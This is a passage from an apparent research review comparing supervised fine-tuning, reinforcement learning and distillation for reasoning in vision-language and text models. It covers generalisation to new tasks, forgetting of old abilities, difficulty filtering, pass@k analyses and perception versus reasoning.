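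Across six benchmarks, the 7B student averaged 56.5, almost the same as the 56.2 reported for GRPO, but it slowly got worse when training continued to 1,000 steps. Ko and colleagues estimate that the 1% of tokens with the most negative credits made up about 98% of the early training signal. In the triangle example, a teacher probability of 0.0001 for "BC" would lower its credit from −1.95 to −8.9. One such token can outweigh many ordinary ones and suppress a line of reasoning that might have worked. Ko and colleagues limited these credits and later trained only on tokens where the student was uncertain, which raised the average to 57.8 and kept longer training stable. Jin, Min and colleagues report a related problem in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*: the reverse KL divergence makes responses less varied and gives unstable feedback where the teacher is uncertain.

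The evidence for on-policy distillation is therefore strongest when the student is small, training questions are few, and the teacher finishes its solutions and writes much like the student. MMVistaReason's use of the method partly fits these conditions because its teachers were specialists trained from the same supervised model as the student. The case for choosing on-policy distillation over reinforcement learning is weak when a developer has many questions with checkable answers. GRPO outperformed it in the ZPPO comparison and in Yoon and colleagues' experiment, and roughly matched it in Ko and colleagues'.

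None of these experiments with images used a student with more than nine billion parameters. They also provide little evidence about teachers that reason at length about images, since Yang and colleagues used an ordinary instruction-tuned teacher, and VOLD's teacher could reason at length but saw only text. A long-reasoning teacher might give better feedback, but it could also teach the student to keep rechecking until it runs out of tokens, as the 27-billion-parameter teacher in the PRFT experiments did through supervised training. Yang and colleagues suggest first training the teacher to continue from a student's failed attempts and finish the problem, but have not tried it.

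## Do the gains hold outside the training distribution?

In most direct comparisons, gains from reinforcement learning have carried over to new kinds of questions better than gains from supervised training. The size of the gap depends heavily on what the supervised model learned to copy. The gap is very large when the model learned from short expert answers. It almost disappears when the model learned from many traces that resemble its own writing, although the evidence for this comes from text-only models.

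The term "out-of-distribution" covers several quite different tests. For a model trained on geometry diagrams, they might be:

- Changed rules or appearance within the same task, such as diagrams drawn in white on black
- A new reasoning subject, such as a physics question about a circuit diagram
- A visual task that needs little reasoning, such as reading a street sign in a photograph
- A text-only task, such as an algebra problem with no picture

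### Changed rules and changed appearance

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks, each with a text version and an image version. They tested the model only on variants of the tasks it was trained on, though the paper's title has become a slogan for the whole debate.

In the card game GeneralPoints, the model must combine the values of four playing cards into a formula that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the rule test. For example, with an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king, the formula 3 × 10 − 6 × 1 = 24 works if the king counts as 10. If the king counts as 13, that formula gives 33, and the model needs a different one, such as (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3. In the appearance test, a model trained on black suits has to play with red ones.

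In the navigation task V-IRL, the model follows written directions through street-view photographs and must recognize landmarks along the way. It trains with compass directions such as "northeast", and the rule test uses relative directions such as "slightly right". In the appearance test, a model trained on routes in New York follows 18 new routes in nine cities around the world.

Both methods started from the same model, which had already received some supervised training, and then used equal amounts of compute. The table gives accuracy on the changed versions.

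| Test | At the start | After more supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| New card values, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| New directions, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| New directions, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Red cards, images | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| New cities, images | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

Reinforcement learning raised every score, and further supervised training lowered every one. In new cities, the model completed 3 of 18 routes before further training, 2 after supervised training and 14 after reinforcement learning. The drop of one route could be luck, but the gain from reinforcement learning is far too large for that. The scores for new directions count individual steps rather than whole routes, and with images, neither method completed more than 1% of whole routes.

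The supervised model also never learned the image version of the card game well. In ten further runs with different learning rates and different parts of the model frozen, its accuracy under the original rules never exceeded about 30%. Its low score on red cards may therefore be partly because it hadn't learned the original game well.

The set-up suited reinforcement learning in other ways. A program flagged wrong answers and let the model try again, up to five times in the card game. Reinforcement learning used this feedback in training, while the supervised runs used single correct answers. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy on the text game's new rule by 6 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only about 0.5 points with one. Chu and colleagues also tried supervised examples that included mistakes and feedback, but accuracy under the new rule still fell. With images, the reward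 also penalized misreading a card or missing a landmark, so it trained perception directly.

The supervised model learned to copy short expert answers. In the card game, each answer listed the cards, their values and a correct formula, but none of the trial and error needed to find that formula. The study is therefore good evidence that training on expert answers can generalize badly, but weak evidence about distilling reasoning.

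Without the initial supervised stage, reinforcement learning failed on the text card game, because the original model's rambling responses made it impossible to extract an answer to reward. It also could not restore a heavily overtrained supervised model's performance on the new directions.

### The same card game with reasoning traces

Chu and colleagues concluded that memorization comes from supervised training itself, not from the data. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* by repeating the text version of the game with reasoning traces as targets. They also varied the rules during training, with each prompt stating how much the face cards were worth. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

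| Training | Face cards count as 10, as in standard training | 5 | 12 | 11, 12 and 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 61 | 23 | 7 | 6 |
| Short answers, varied rules | 78 | 71 | 9 | 7 |
| Reasoning traces | 95 | 90 | 85 | 86 |
| Reasoning traces, varied rules | 96 | 93 | 90 | 89 |
| Reinforcement learning | 93 | 80 | 82 | 80 |

On the rule that Chu and colleagues had tested, training on traces raised accuracy from 6% to 86%, slightly higher than with reinforcement learning. A Llama model improved from 0% to 86%.

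The results also suggest that the original test combined two difficulties, obeying a new instruction and calculating with numbers above 10, which never appeared in training. Varying the rules mostly solved the first, since accuracy rose to 71% when face cards counted as 5, but it had almost no effect when they counted as 12. Reasoning traces helped with both difficulties.

The Llama model trained without traces or varied rules ignored rule changes in the prompt. When the researchers stated a new rule but graded its answers by the old one, it scored 68%, almost the same as on the original game.

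Training on traces was not always enough for a model to generalize. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, the trace-trained Qwen model scored 22% when the prompt replaced the names of the four moves with arbitrary symbols. Varying the names during training raised this to 100%, compared with 55% for reinforcement learning.

The supervised models learned from traces written by a Qwen3-8B model that the researchers had first trained on each task with reinforcement learning, so their results also depend partly on reinforcement learning. The researchers chose the best version of each model using the test scores, so all the results are probably somewhat high. The experiment used only text, so it does not show whether traces would have helped a model that first had to read the cards from a picture.

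A survey by Yu and colleagues cites several other text studies in which models trained without written reasoning also generalized poorly. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* explores another possible remedy, filtering the supervised examples.

### New reasoning subjects

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, another text-only study, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on mathematics helps with other subjects. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics questions, using either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning on correct traces from the larger Qwen3-32B. Each score below is an average over four tests.

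| Tests | Before training | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

The supervised model's gain on other kinds of reasoning comes almost entirely from ACPBench, a planning test on which the original model scored only 10.7%. On the remaining three tests, which cover science, coding and medicine, the average rose from 36.6 to 37.5 with supervised training and to 46.2 with reinforcement learning. In coding, supervised training lowered accuracy from 29.7% to 21.9%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 40.6%.

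Huan and colleagues also examined more than 20 existing reasoning models and found the same general pattern. Those models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence.

In their text-only experiment, Hou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B only on mathematics, then tested it on 12 benchmarks in other areas, including science, planning and common sense. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. The results of supervised training depended on where the traces came from and how many there were.

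| Source of the traces | One trace per question | About 138,000 traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, a stronger model | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after reinforcement learning | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| Best mixture of the two | 40.1 | 44.4 |

The choice between these two sources had made little difference in mathematics, but here the stronger teacher was clearly worse. Training on a large number of traces from the closer teacher matched reinforcement learning. Hou and colleagues say the best mixture generalizes better than reinforcement learning, but its lead of 0.6 points is about the size of the uncertainty from the test questions alone, and they trained each model only once. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture again tied with reinforcement learning, scoring 42.6 to its 42.5.

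The number of distinct traces mattered more than the amount of training. A model trained on a smaller set of traces, repeated to match the compute, did worse on the general tests. The researchers suggest that a larger set covers more of the rare solution methods. A language model sorted the methods in the traces into 138 types, and models trained on larger sets used the rare types more often. On one benchmark, removing traces with rare methods cut the number of correct answers that used those methods from 108 to 40. But the researchers don't report how this changed overall accuracy, so their explanation is plausible but not established.

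A developer can't use this result to avoid reinforcement learning, since the best traces came from a model that had already been through it.

Some of the apparent failure to generalize may also come from answers in the wrong format. MMLU-Pro has up to ten options per question, so guessing should give about 10%. The model trained on one Qwen3-14B trace per question scored 1.1%, and 0.8% on the closely related MMLU-Pro+. Without these two benchmarks, its average is 41.7, against 44.7 for the model trained with reinforcement learning, and the gap shrinks from 8.9 points to 3.0. Unusable answers still make a model worse, but they are easier to fix than a lack of reasoning ability.

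The evidence on whether gains extend to new subjects is more limited for questions with images. In both the Huawei comparison and MMFineReason, training mostly on mathematics raised scores much more on MathVerse than on MMMU, the closest common test of other subjects. Little of either method's gain in mathematics therefore extended to other subjects, perhaps because many MMMU questions require knowledge that neither method teaches.

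### Everyday visual questions and text

In *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yu and colleagues also compared supervised training and GRPO on five visual benchmarks that need little deliberate reasoning. The two methods' average scores were within about a point of each other for all three models, but the methods did well on different kinds of question. The next table separates the two open-ended benchmarks (MMVet and MMVet-Hard) from the three with fixed answers (RealWorldQA, HallusionBench and MMBench).

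| Model | Type of question | Before training | Supervised | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Open-ended | 49.5 | 58.2 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Fixed answers | 74.5 | 71.8 | 74.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Open-ended | 50.3 | 56.6 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Fixed answers | 72.4 | 70.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Open-ended | 59.2 | 57.5 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Fixed answers | 76.1 | 73.9 | 77.0 |

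GRPO preserved or slightly improved performance on fixed-answer questions, while supervised training lowered it for every model. Most of that drop was on RealWorldQA, where scores fell by four to seven points. Supervised training did better on open-ended questions, where a language model graded the answers from 0 to 1. GRPO lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on these questions by seven points. This is similar to the Vero experiments, where rewarding only short, checkable answers made a model worse at describing images.

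Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the strongest model, averaged 69.3 across the five benchmarks before training, and every trained version scored lower, between 65.8 and 67.5. Whichever method the researchers used, training improved its mathematics by roughly five to seven points but made it slightly worse at ordinary visual questions.

Yu and colleagues also tested the models on text benchmarks after training them on questions with images. The benchmarks were MATH-500 and two sets of difficult academic questions, GPQA and MMLU-Pro. Supervised training improved on the original models and scored slightly higher than GRPO. Supervised training followed by GRPO matched or beat supervised training alone. These results show that reasoning learned with images can carry over to text, though the benchmarks don't test whether it helps with ordinary conversation.

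Huan and colleagues found much larger losses on text tasks that need little reasoning. Supervised training lowered their model's accuracy on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 69.2% to 42.3%. On HaluEval, a test of detecting invented information in a text, it fell from 35.7% to 2.3%. A score that low on yes-or-no questions suggests the model usually failed to give a usable answer. Supervised training on Qwen3-32B's responses without its long thinking also lowered the two scores, to 41.4% and 3.3%, so long traces are not the only possible cause.

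Yu and colleagues suspect that their supervised models lost little because Qwen2.5-VL models had written the traces. To check, they trained on another dataset, Eureka-Distill, and saw larger losses on HallusionBench, MMBench and MMStar. Eureka-Distill comes from the Huawei study, in which a Qwen2.5-VL model also wrote the traces, after learning to reason from DeepSeek-R1's examples. Yu and colleagues describe these traces as coming from a different kind of source, but the important difference may be the style of reasoning rather than the model family. The questions in the two datasets also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the traces.

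Yu and colleagues also tested the supervised model with and without a prompt telling it to reason. The prompt made only a marginal difference, which suggests that overthinking at test time isn't the main cause of the losses.

### Comparing the types of shift

The table below shows supervised training's lead over reinforcement learning on each test, in points. Negative numbers mean reinforcement learning did better.

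| Type of shift | Study | Model | What the supervised model copied | Supervised lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, images | Chu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | Short expert answers | −8.6 |
| New directions, images | Chu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | Short expert answers | −42.5 |
| Red cards, images | Chu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | Short expert answers | −27.5 |
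| New cities, images | Chu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | Short expert answers | −66.7 |
| New card values, text | Lin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Short expert answers | −74 |
| New card values, text | Lin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Traces from Qwen3-8B after RL | +6 |
| New reasoning subjects, text | Huan and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base | Traces from Qwen3-32B | −5.7 |
| New reasoning subjects, text | Hou and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 138,000 traces from Qwen3-14B | −7.1 |
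| New reasoning subjects, text | Hou and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 138,000 traces from Qwen2.5-7B after RL | −0.1 |
| Visual tasks, little reasoning | Yu and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-7B | Traces from Qwen2.5-VL | +1.1 |
| Visual tasks, little reasoning | Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Traces from Qwen2.5-VL | −0.5 |
| Visual tasks, little reasoning | Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Traces from Qwen2.5-VL | +0.3 |
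| Text tasks, little reasoning | Huan and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base | Traces from Qwen3-32B | −32.1 |
| Text reasoning after visual training | Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Traces from Qwen2.5-VL | Slightly positive |

Most of the largest deficits come from training on short answers. Training on reasoning traces usually reduces the gap, and traces close to the student's own style reduce it most. But a teacher from the same family is not enough. Huan and colleagues used a Qwen teacher for a Qwen student and still saw a large loss on tasks that need little reasoning, possibly because their student was a pre-trained model without instruction tuning and learned how to respond to prompts mainly from mathematics traces.

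### Mathematics, Qwen and contamination

The evidence from visual tasks is narrow. Chu and colleagues used a Llama model, but their supervised training didn't involve long reasoning. The comparisons with visual reasoning traces mostly involved Qwen models tested on mathematics. Yu and colleagues acknowledge both limits and call for tests of common sense and spatial reasoning.

Relying on one model family is risky because the effect of training depends on what the model already knows. Hou and colleagues cite studies in which reasoning performance improved under suitable conditions even with random rewards. Such a gain can't come from information in the rewards, so it may not appear in a model with different pre-training.

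A benchmark can also share sources with the training data despite having a different name. Yu and colleagues took some of their training questions from Geometry3K, ChartQA, FigureQA and ScienceQA, and MathVista contains questions from several of the same datasets. A higher MathVista score after this training is therefore mostly an in-distribution gain, even if no question appears in both. MathVision's competition problems are further from the training data, and the gains on them were smaller.

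Overlap between test questions and pre-training data is harder to detect. Both methods start from the same model, so a leaked question doesn't automatically favor either one. But if reinforcement learning makes the model give a remembered answer more reliably, the result could look like better reasoning. Changing the rules of a task only partly guards against this, because the model may already know the new rule. People often play the 24 game with face cards worth 11, 12 and 13, so Llama had probably encountered Chu and colleagues' "unseen" rule before they trained it.

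In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided some of this guesswork by using OLMo 2, a family of text models whose full training data is public. They compared versions with and without reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems that were in the training data, such as the GSM8K training set, and on problems that were not. Reinforcement learning appeared to build new reasoning ability in the smaller models, while it mainly helped the larger ones reach a correct answer in fewer attempts. The benefits were weaker in coding. A comparable test of visual reasoning would need a vision-language model whose training data, including images, is equally open.

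## Why might the two methods generalise differently?

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for why reinforcement learning tends to generalise better than supervised training. A model trained with reinforcement learning may learn little from questions that are too hard for it, change its behaviour less, or mostly become more reliable at what it could already do. All three explanations imply that supervised training would generalise better with the right examples, but each implies different examples.

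### Skipping the hardest questions

In *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, Lu, Feng and colleagues argue that GRPO in effect filters the training data, because the model learns only from questions it sometimes gets right. Supervised training does no such filtering, so if they are right, it should generalise as well as GRPO once the hardest questions are removed.

To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-VL to name the objects in photographs from 100 ImageNet categories. The model first answered every question eight times. Questions it always got right counted as easy, those it never got right as hard, and the rest as medium. They then trained a separate copy of the model on each difficulty level, using the same number of questions for each. Two of the tests were out-of-distribution. ImageNet-R has artistic versions of the objects, and ImageNet-A has natural photographs that are unusually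 hard to classify. The table gives the accuracy of the seven-billion-parameter model.

| Supervised examples | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3 | 57.3 | 41.1 |
| Easy | 79.2 | 59.4 | 42.2 |
| Medium | 85.5 | 58.7 | 42.5 |
| Hard | 85.3 | 43.3 | 34.9 |

Training on the hard examples raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs by 7.08 points but cut it by 14.07 points on ImageNet-R. The medium examples produced the same gain without the loss. Hard examples hurt performance much less on a second task, drawing a box around a described object. The seven-billion-parameter model lost at most one point on the out-of-distribution tests.

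Lu and colleagues then compared GRPO with what they call difficulty-curated supervised fine-tuning, which drops the hard examples. The next table gives averages over four out-of-distribution tests, two for each task.

| Training | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7 | 59.1 |
| Supervised, all examples | 56.5 | 57.6 |
| GRPO | 58.3 | 59.5 |
| Supervised, medium only | 59.0 | 60.4 |
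| Supervised, easy and medium | 59.4 | 61.1 |

(The paper prints 62.1 for the last score, but the four results it lists average 61.1.)

Both filtered versions beat GRPO. GRPO ended less than a point above the starting model, so its advantage over ordinary supervised training came more from avoiding damage than from learning something that generalised. Hard examples made up only 13.5% of the ImageNet training set. Even a 5% share lowered the ImageNet-R score by 3.7 points compared with having none, perhaps because these examples produced much larger weight updates.

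Most of these runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights while freezing the original ones. When the researchers trained all the weights of the smaller model, GRPO scored 50.6% on ImageNet-R, compared with 35.0% for ordinary supervised training and 45.0% for training on medium examples only. Filtering the examples this way therefore closed about two-thirds of the gap for the smaller model, and it closed the whole gap for the larger one.

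The main limitation is that classification and box-drawing need almost no written reasoning, since the target is one word or a few coordinates. A worked solution might show the model how to reach an answer it never gives on its own, but a bare label doesn't. One experiment did use reasoning chains, in the form of about 6,400 correct solutions that a larger model, GLM-4.5, wrote for school mathematics and science questions. The scores are averages over six reasoning benchmarks.

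| Training | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, all GLM-4.5 solutions | 48.5 | 53.9 |
| Supervised, the model's own correct solutions | 47.6 | 53.2 |
| GRPO | 48.1 | 53.1 |
| Supervised, GLM-4.5 solutions to medium questions | 50.1 | 55.3 |

The filter added about 1.5 points. But ordinary supervised training was already slightly ahead of GRPO, so there was no advantage of reinforcement learning to explain here. The researchers also didn't train on hard questions alone, so the gain may have come from dropping the easy ones.

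Other work on reasoning traces gives little support to the idea that hard questions are harmful. In MMFineReason, training on only the 7% of questions that a smaller reasoning model always failed produced most of the gain, and in OpenMMReasoner, filtering by difficulty lowered the average score. Yu and colleagues' survey of supervised fine-tuning cites some studies that favor harder problems and others that remove the hardest. The difficulty explanation therefore has good support for short answers but little for long reasoning.

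### Staying close to the original model

When answers are one word long, a "hard" question is nearly the same thing as a question the model is unlikely to answer correctly in any one attempt. A model that fails eight times out of eight probably gives the correct answer a very low probability, so training has to change the model a lot to make that answer likely. The damage may come from the size of this change rather than from difficulty itself.

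Reinforcement learning can often raise accuracy with a smaller change. Take the earlier triangle question, and suppose 40% of the model's responses reach 70° by subtracting 40° from 180° and halving the result. Another 10% reach it by drawing a line from A that splits the triangle into two right triangles. The other 50% are wrong. Reinforcement learning rewards both methods, so it could remove the wrong responses and keep the correct ones in the same proportions, 80% and 20%. The KL divergence of this new distribution from the original is

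0.8 × log(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.69

If a teacher always splits the triangle, supervised training pushes the student towards using that method every time. The divergence is then log(1/0.1) ≈ 2.30. Both models would always be right, but the supervised one would have moved much further from where it started.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove that, under simplifying assumptions, this kind of reinforcement learning ends at the fully correct distribution closest to the starting model's. They also argue that a smaller change means less forgetting. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can, with dozens of settings for each method. At similar accuracy on the new task, the supervised models had lost much more of their performance on older tasks.

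Their measure of change is the average, over prompts x from the new task, of

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ_y π₀(y | x) log [ π₀(y | x) / π(y | x) ]

where π₀ is the original model, π is the trained one, and y runs over the possible responses. It is large if the trained model rarely gives responses that the original favored. (The triangle calculation, like the proof, has the two models the other way round. In experiments this reversed version predicted forgetting almost as well.)

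The most thorough test of the measure used a very small network that learned to tell whether handwritten digits were odd or even. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so the network could be right in many ways. The divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about recognizing clothes, a second task. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%. In the language models, the divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

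If this explanation is right, supervised training should cause no more forgetting than reinforcement learning when its targets are close enough to the original model. This held in the small network. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose the correct labels that minimized divergence from the original model, supervised training caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning caused about as much forgetting as reinforcement learning itself. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a larger change on a new task disrupts old abilities.

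### Does this hold for vision-language models?

*RL's Razor* did not test questions about images; its robot model uses a camera but outputs movements. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*. They cut photographs into nine pieces, shuffled them, and trained Qwen2.5-VL to give the correct order, which the original model never did. They then tested the trained models on older tasks, including locating objects (RefCOCO) and reading documents (DocVQA).

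| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Jigsaw | RefCOCO | DocVQA | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 90.0 | 94.4 | 51.3 |
| GRPO | 75 | 89.4 | 94.4 | 50.0 |
| Supervised, answers only | 80 | 32.9 | 67.1 | 22.4 |
| Supervised, GPT-4o traces | 78 | 52.5 | 92.1 | 46.1 |
| Supervised, traces from the GRPO model | 81 | 81.4 | 93.5 | 48.8 |

Training on traces from the GRPO model caused much less forgetting than training on GPT-4o's. Zhang and colleagues measured closeness by perplexity instead of KL divergence, and the GRPO traces had lower perplexity under the original model. But GPT-4o's traces were probably also worse, since GPT-4o can't solve these puzzles and wrote its reasoning after being given the answer. Some of the forgetting was also due to format. The model trained on answers alone often responded to RefCOCO questions with a list of numbers, as if they were jigsaw puzzles.

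Another result suggests that familiar wording matters more than correct reasoning. The researchers took traces from early in GRPO training, when the model solved fewer than 5% of the puzzles, and attached the correct answers. Supervised training on these traces worked about as well as training on traces from the finished model, for both the jigsaws and the older tasks.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always protect old abilities. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a series of visual tasks and found that reinforcement learning largely preserved what the model could already do. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, object that those tasks came from datasets released two to seven years before the model, which may have made them easy to retain. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B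 on five recent tasks in a row, including navigation, puzzles and financial charts. Its average on 11 other tests fell from 59.5 to 53.1 with GRPO and to 44.9 with supervised training. But on everyday photographs (RealWorldQA), its score fell from 68.2% to 47.6% with GRPO and only to 51.2% with supervised training.

Luo and colleagues also disagree with *RL's Razor* about what to measure. They argue that forgetting depends on how much the model's behavior changes on the old tasks, and that the change on the new task is a good guide only if the tasks are similar. In their experiments, a KL penalty on the new task did not reliably reduce forgetting. They prove that the loss of reward on an old task is at most

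B × √(H × D / 2)

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum response length in tokens, and D is the average divergence per token on the old task. This guarantee is weak for long reasoning. At 1,000 tokens, the bound is lower than the full range of rewards only if D is below 0.002. The better evidence is that a training method designed to limit changes on old tasks raised the average on the 11 tests to 64.3, higher than before training. *CFA* (2026) also finds that forgetting in vision-language reinforcement learning follows changes in the model's outputs rather than the size of the changes to its weights.

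Learning rate may explain part of the difference between the methods. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) distilled small text models on responses written by either the student or the teacher, keeping everything else the same. At the lower of two learning rates, performance on older tasks changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times higher, it fell by 11 to 14 points. Whether the student or the teacher wrote the responses made little difference by comparison. In the jigsaw study, supervised training used ten times the learning rate of GRPO, which probably exaggerates the difference between those two methods. This does not affect the comparison between the three supervised models, which shared the same settings.

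This doesn't refute *RL's Razor*, because all the students in Piskorz and colleagues' experiments were trained to match a teacher. Reinforcement learning has no teacher to match, so it may still end closer to the original model. Student-written responses also helped with harder versions of an arithmetic puzzle, but extending new skills is different from retaining old ones. Closeness to the original model mainly explains why reinforcement learning does less damage to unrelated tasks, and is a weaker explanation for gains on new kinds of problem.

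### New abilities or better odds?

The third explanation is that reinforcement learning mostly raises the probability of solutions the model could already find. Those solutions draw on broad pre-training, so they may still work when the questions change, whereas a supervised model may have learned a procedure that fits only its training examples.

Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a question succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a test has two questions. The original model solves the first 20% of the time and the second 1% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 80% of the time and never solves the second. Its pass@1, or ordinary accuracy, has risen from 10.5% to 40%. But with 256 attempts, the original model almost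 certainly solves the first question and has a 92% chance of solving the second, so its pass@256 is 96%, compared with 50% for the trained model.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning beat the original models when given one or a few attempts, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. This held in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters was ahead of its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised accuracy on the training questions from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of questions solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

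For the visual experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on Geometry3K and tested it on MathVista and MathVision. They removed the multiple-choice questions because random guessing among four options has a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts. With many attempts, the original model again solved a wider range of problems than the trained one. They also read each model's reasoning on eight of the hardest problems it had solved. For both models, seven of the eight problems had at least one valid solution, so luck doesn't explain much of the result. However, the experiment covered only one model trained on one narrow dataset.

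However, there is some good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) trained a vision-language model to find paths through mazes. The original model never solved the more complex mazes in up to 512 attempts, while the trained model solved about 10% of those with two turns. It also solved some mazes that were longer than any in its training. Failing 512 times doesn't prove that success was impossible, since a model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt would fail all 512 about 60% of the time. But the improvement matters either way, because a model that almost never succeeds is of little practical use.

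The jigsaw experiment suggests the same thing. GRPO took the model from 0% to 75%, but this required 27,360 training steps, far more than most studies use. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can go beyond a model's original abilities if it runs for long enough. The reward also gave partial credit for each correctly placed piece, so the model could learn from attempts that failed overall. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure pass@k for the original model. However, even the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B placed pieces about as well as chance, and nine pieces have 362,880 possible orders. A few hundred attempts by the smaller model would therefore probably have solved very few puzzles.

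These results may be compatible. In controlled experiments, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pre-training had covered the task thinly and the training questions were at the edge of what the model could do. Mathematics benchmarks usually don't meet the first condition, but mazes and jigsaws may. Model size could also matter, since Ye and colleagues found signs of new reasoning ability mainly in smaller models.

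If reinforcement learning adds few new solutions, supervised training on a stronger teacher's traces should be better at adding them. Yue and colleagues found that it was, at least for text, where a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts the two were given. But the comparison used publicly released models that differed in amount of training as well as method. Supervised training also doesn't always work by teaching new solutions. The ten examples that were enough in one study cited by Yu and colleagues had corrupted content, so they must mostly have drawn out what the model could already do.

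### The model's own answers and a teacher's

Under all three explanations, supervised training on a model's own correct answers should behave much like reinforcement learning. Such answers exist only for questions the model can sometimes solve, they are close to its usual writing, and they contain nothing from a teacher. This prediction has mostly held. In the reasoning experiment by Lu and colleagues, the two methods differed by about half a point or less. In *RL's Razor*, reinforcing correct responses without penalizing wrong ones preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO. Self-training and reinforcement learning also reached almost the same accuracy in the PRFT experiments.

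The explanations imply different effects from training on a stronger teacher's traces. If closeness to the model's own writing matters most, these traces should cause more forgetting, but if the model is limited by its own range of solutions, they should help. There is evidence for both. Lu and colleagues got their best reasoning scores by training on a teacher's solutions to questions of medium difficulty, but most of their benchmarks and much of their training data covered mathematics. In Hou and colleagues' text-only tests on new subjects, models trained on a stronger teacher's traces did worse than those trained on traces closer to the student's own writing.

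A developer may therefore have to choose between adding abilities and preserving old ones. For vision-language models, researchers have directly tested only whether training preserves old abilities. Yue and colleagues did not measure pass@k for a distilled vision-language model, so their results don't show whether training on a teacher's traces widens the range of image problems a student can solve.

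## Does training improve seeing as well as reasoning?

Training improves a model's reasoning about images more reliably than its perception of them. On puzzles designed to separate the two skills, both supervised training and reinforcement learning raised reasoning accuracy much more than perception accuracy. Reinforcement learning seems to be better for the image encoder than supervised training is, but that doesn't mean it improves perception as much as reasoning. Long reasoning traces may also make perception worse, although most of the evidence comes from comparing released models that differ in many ways.

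### Puzzles that separate the two skills

A model can score higher on an ordinary benchmark by reading the image better or by reasoning better. To tell these apart, *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses two puzzles that a program can draw. In graph coloring, the picture shows seven to nine points joined by lines, and the model must use as few colors as possible to color the points so that no two joined points share a color. In Sudoku, the picture shows a partly filled grid of handwritten digits. The program also stores the exact contents of each picture as text.

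The model first transcribes the picture into words and then reasons. Perception accuracy is the share of pictures it transcribes without error. Reasoning accuracy is the share of puzzles it solves when its transcription is replaced with the correct one. End-to-end accuracy is the share it solves with its own transcription.

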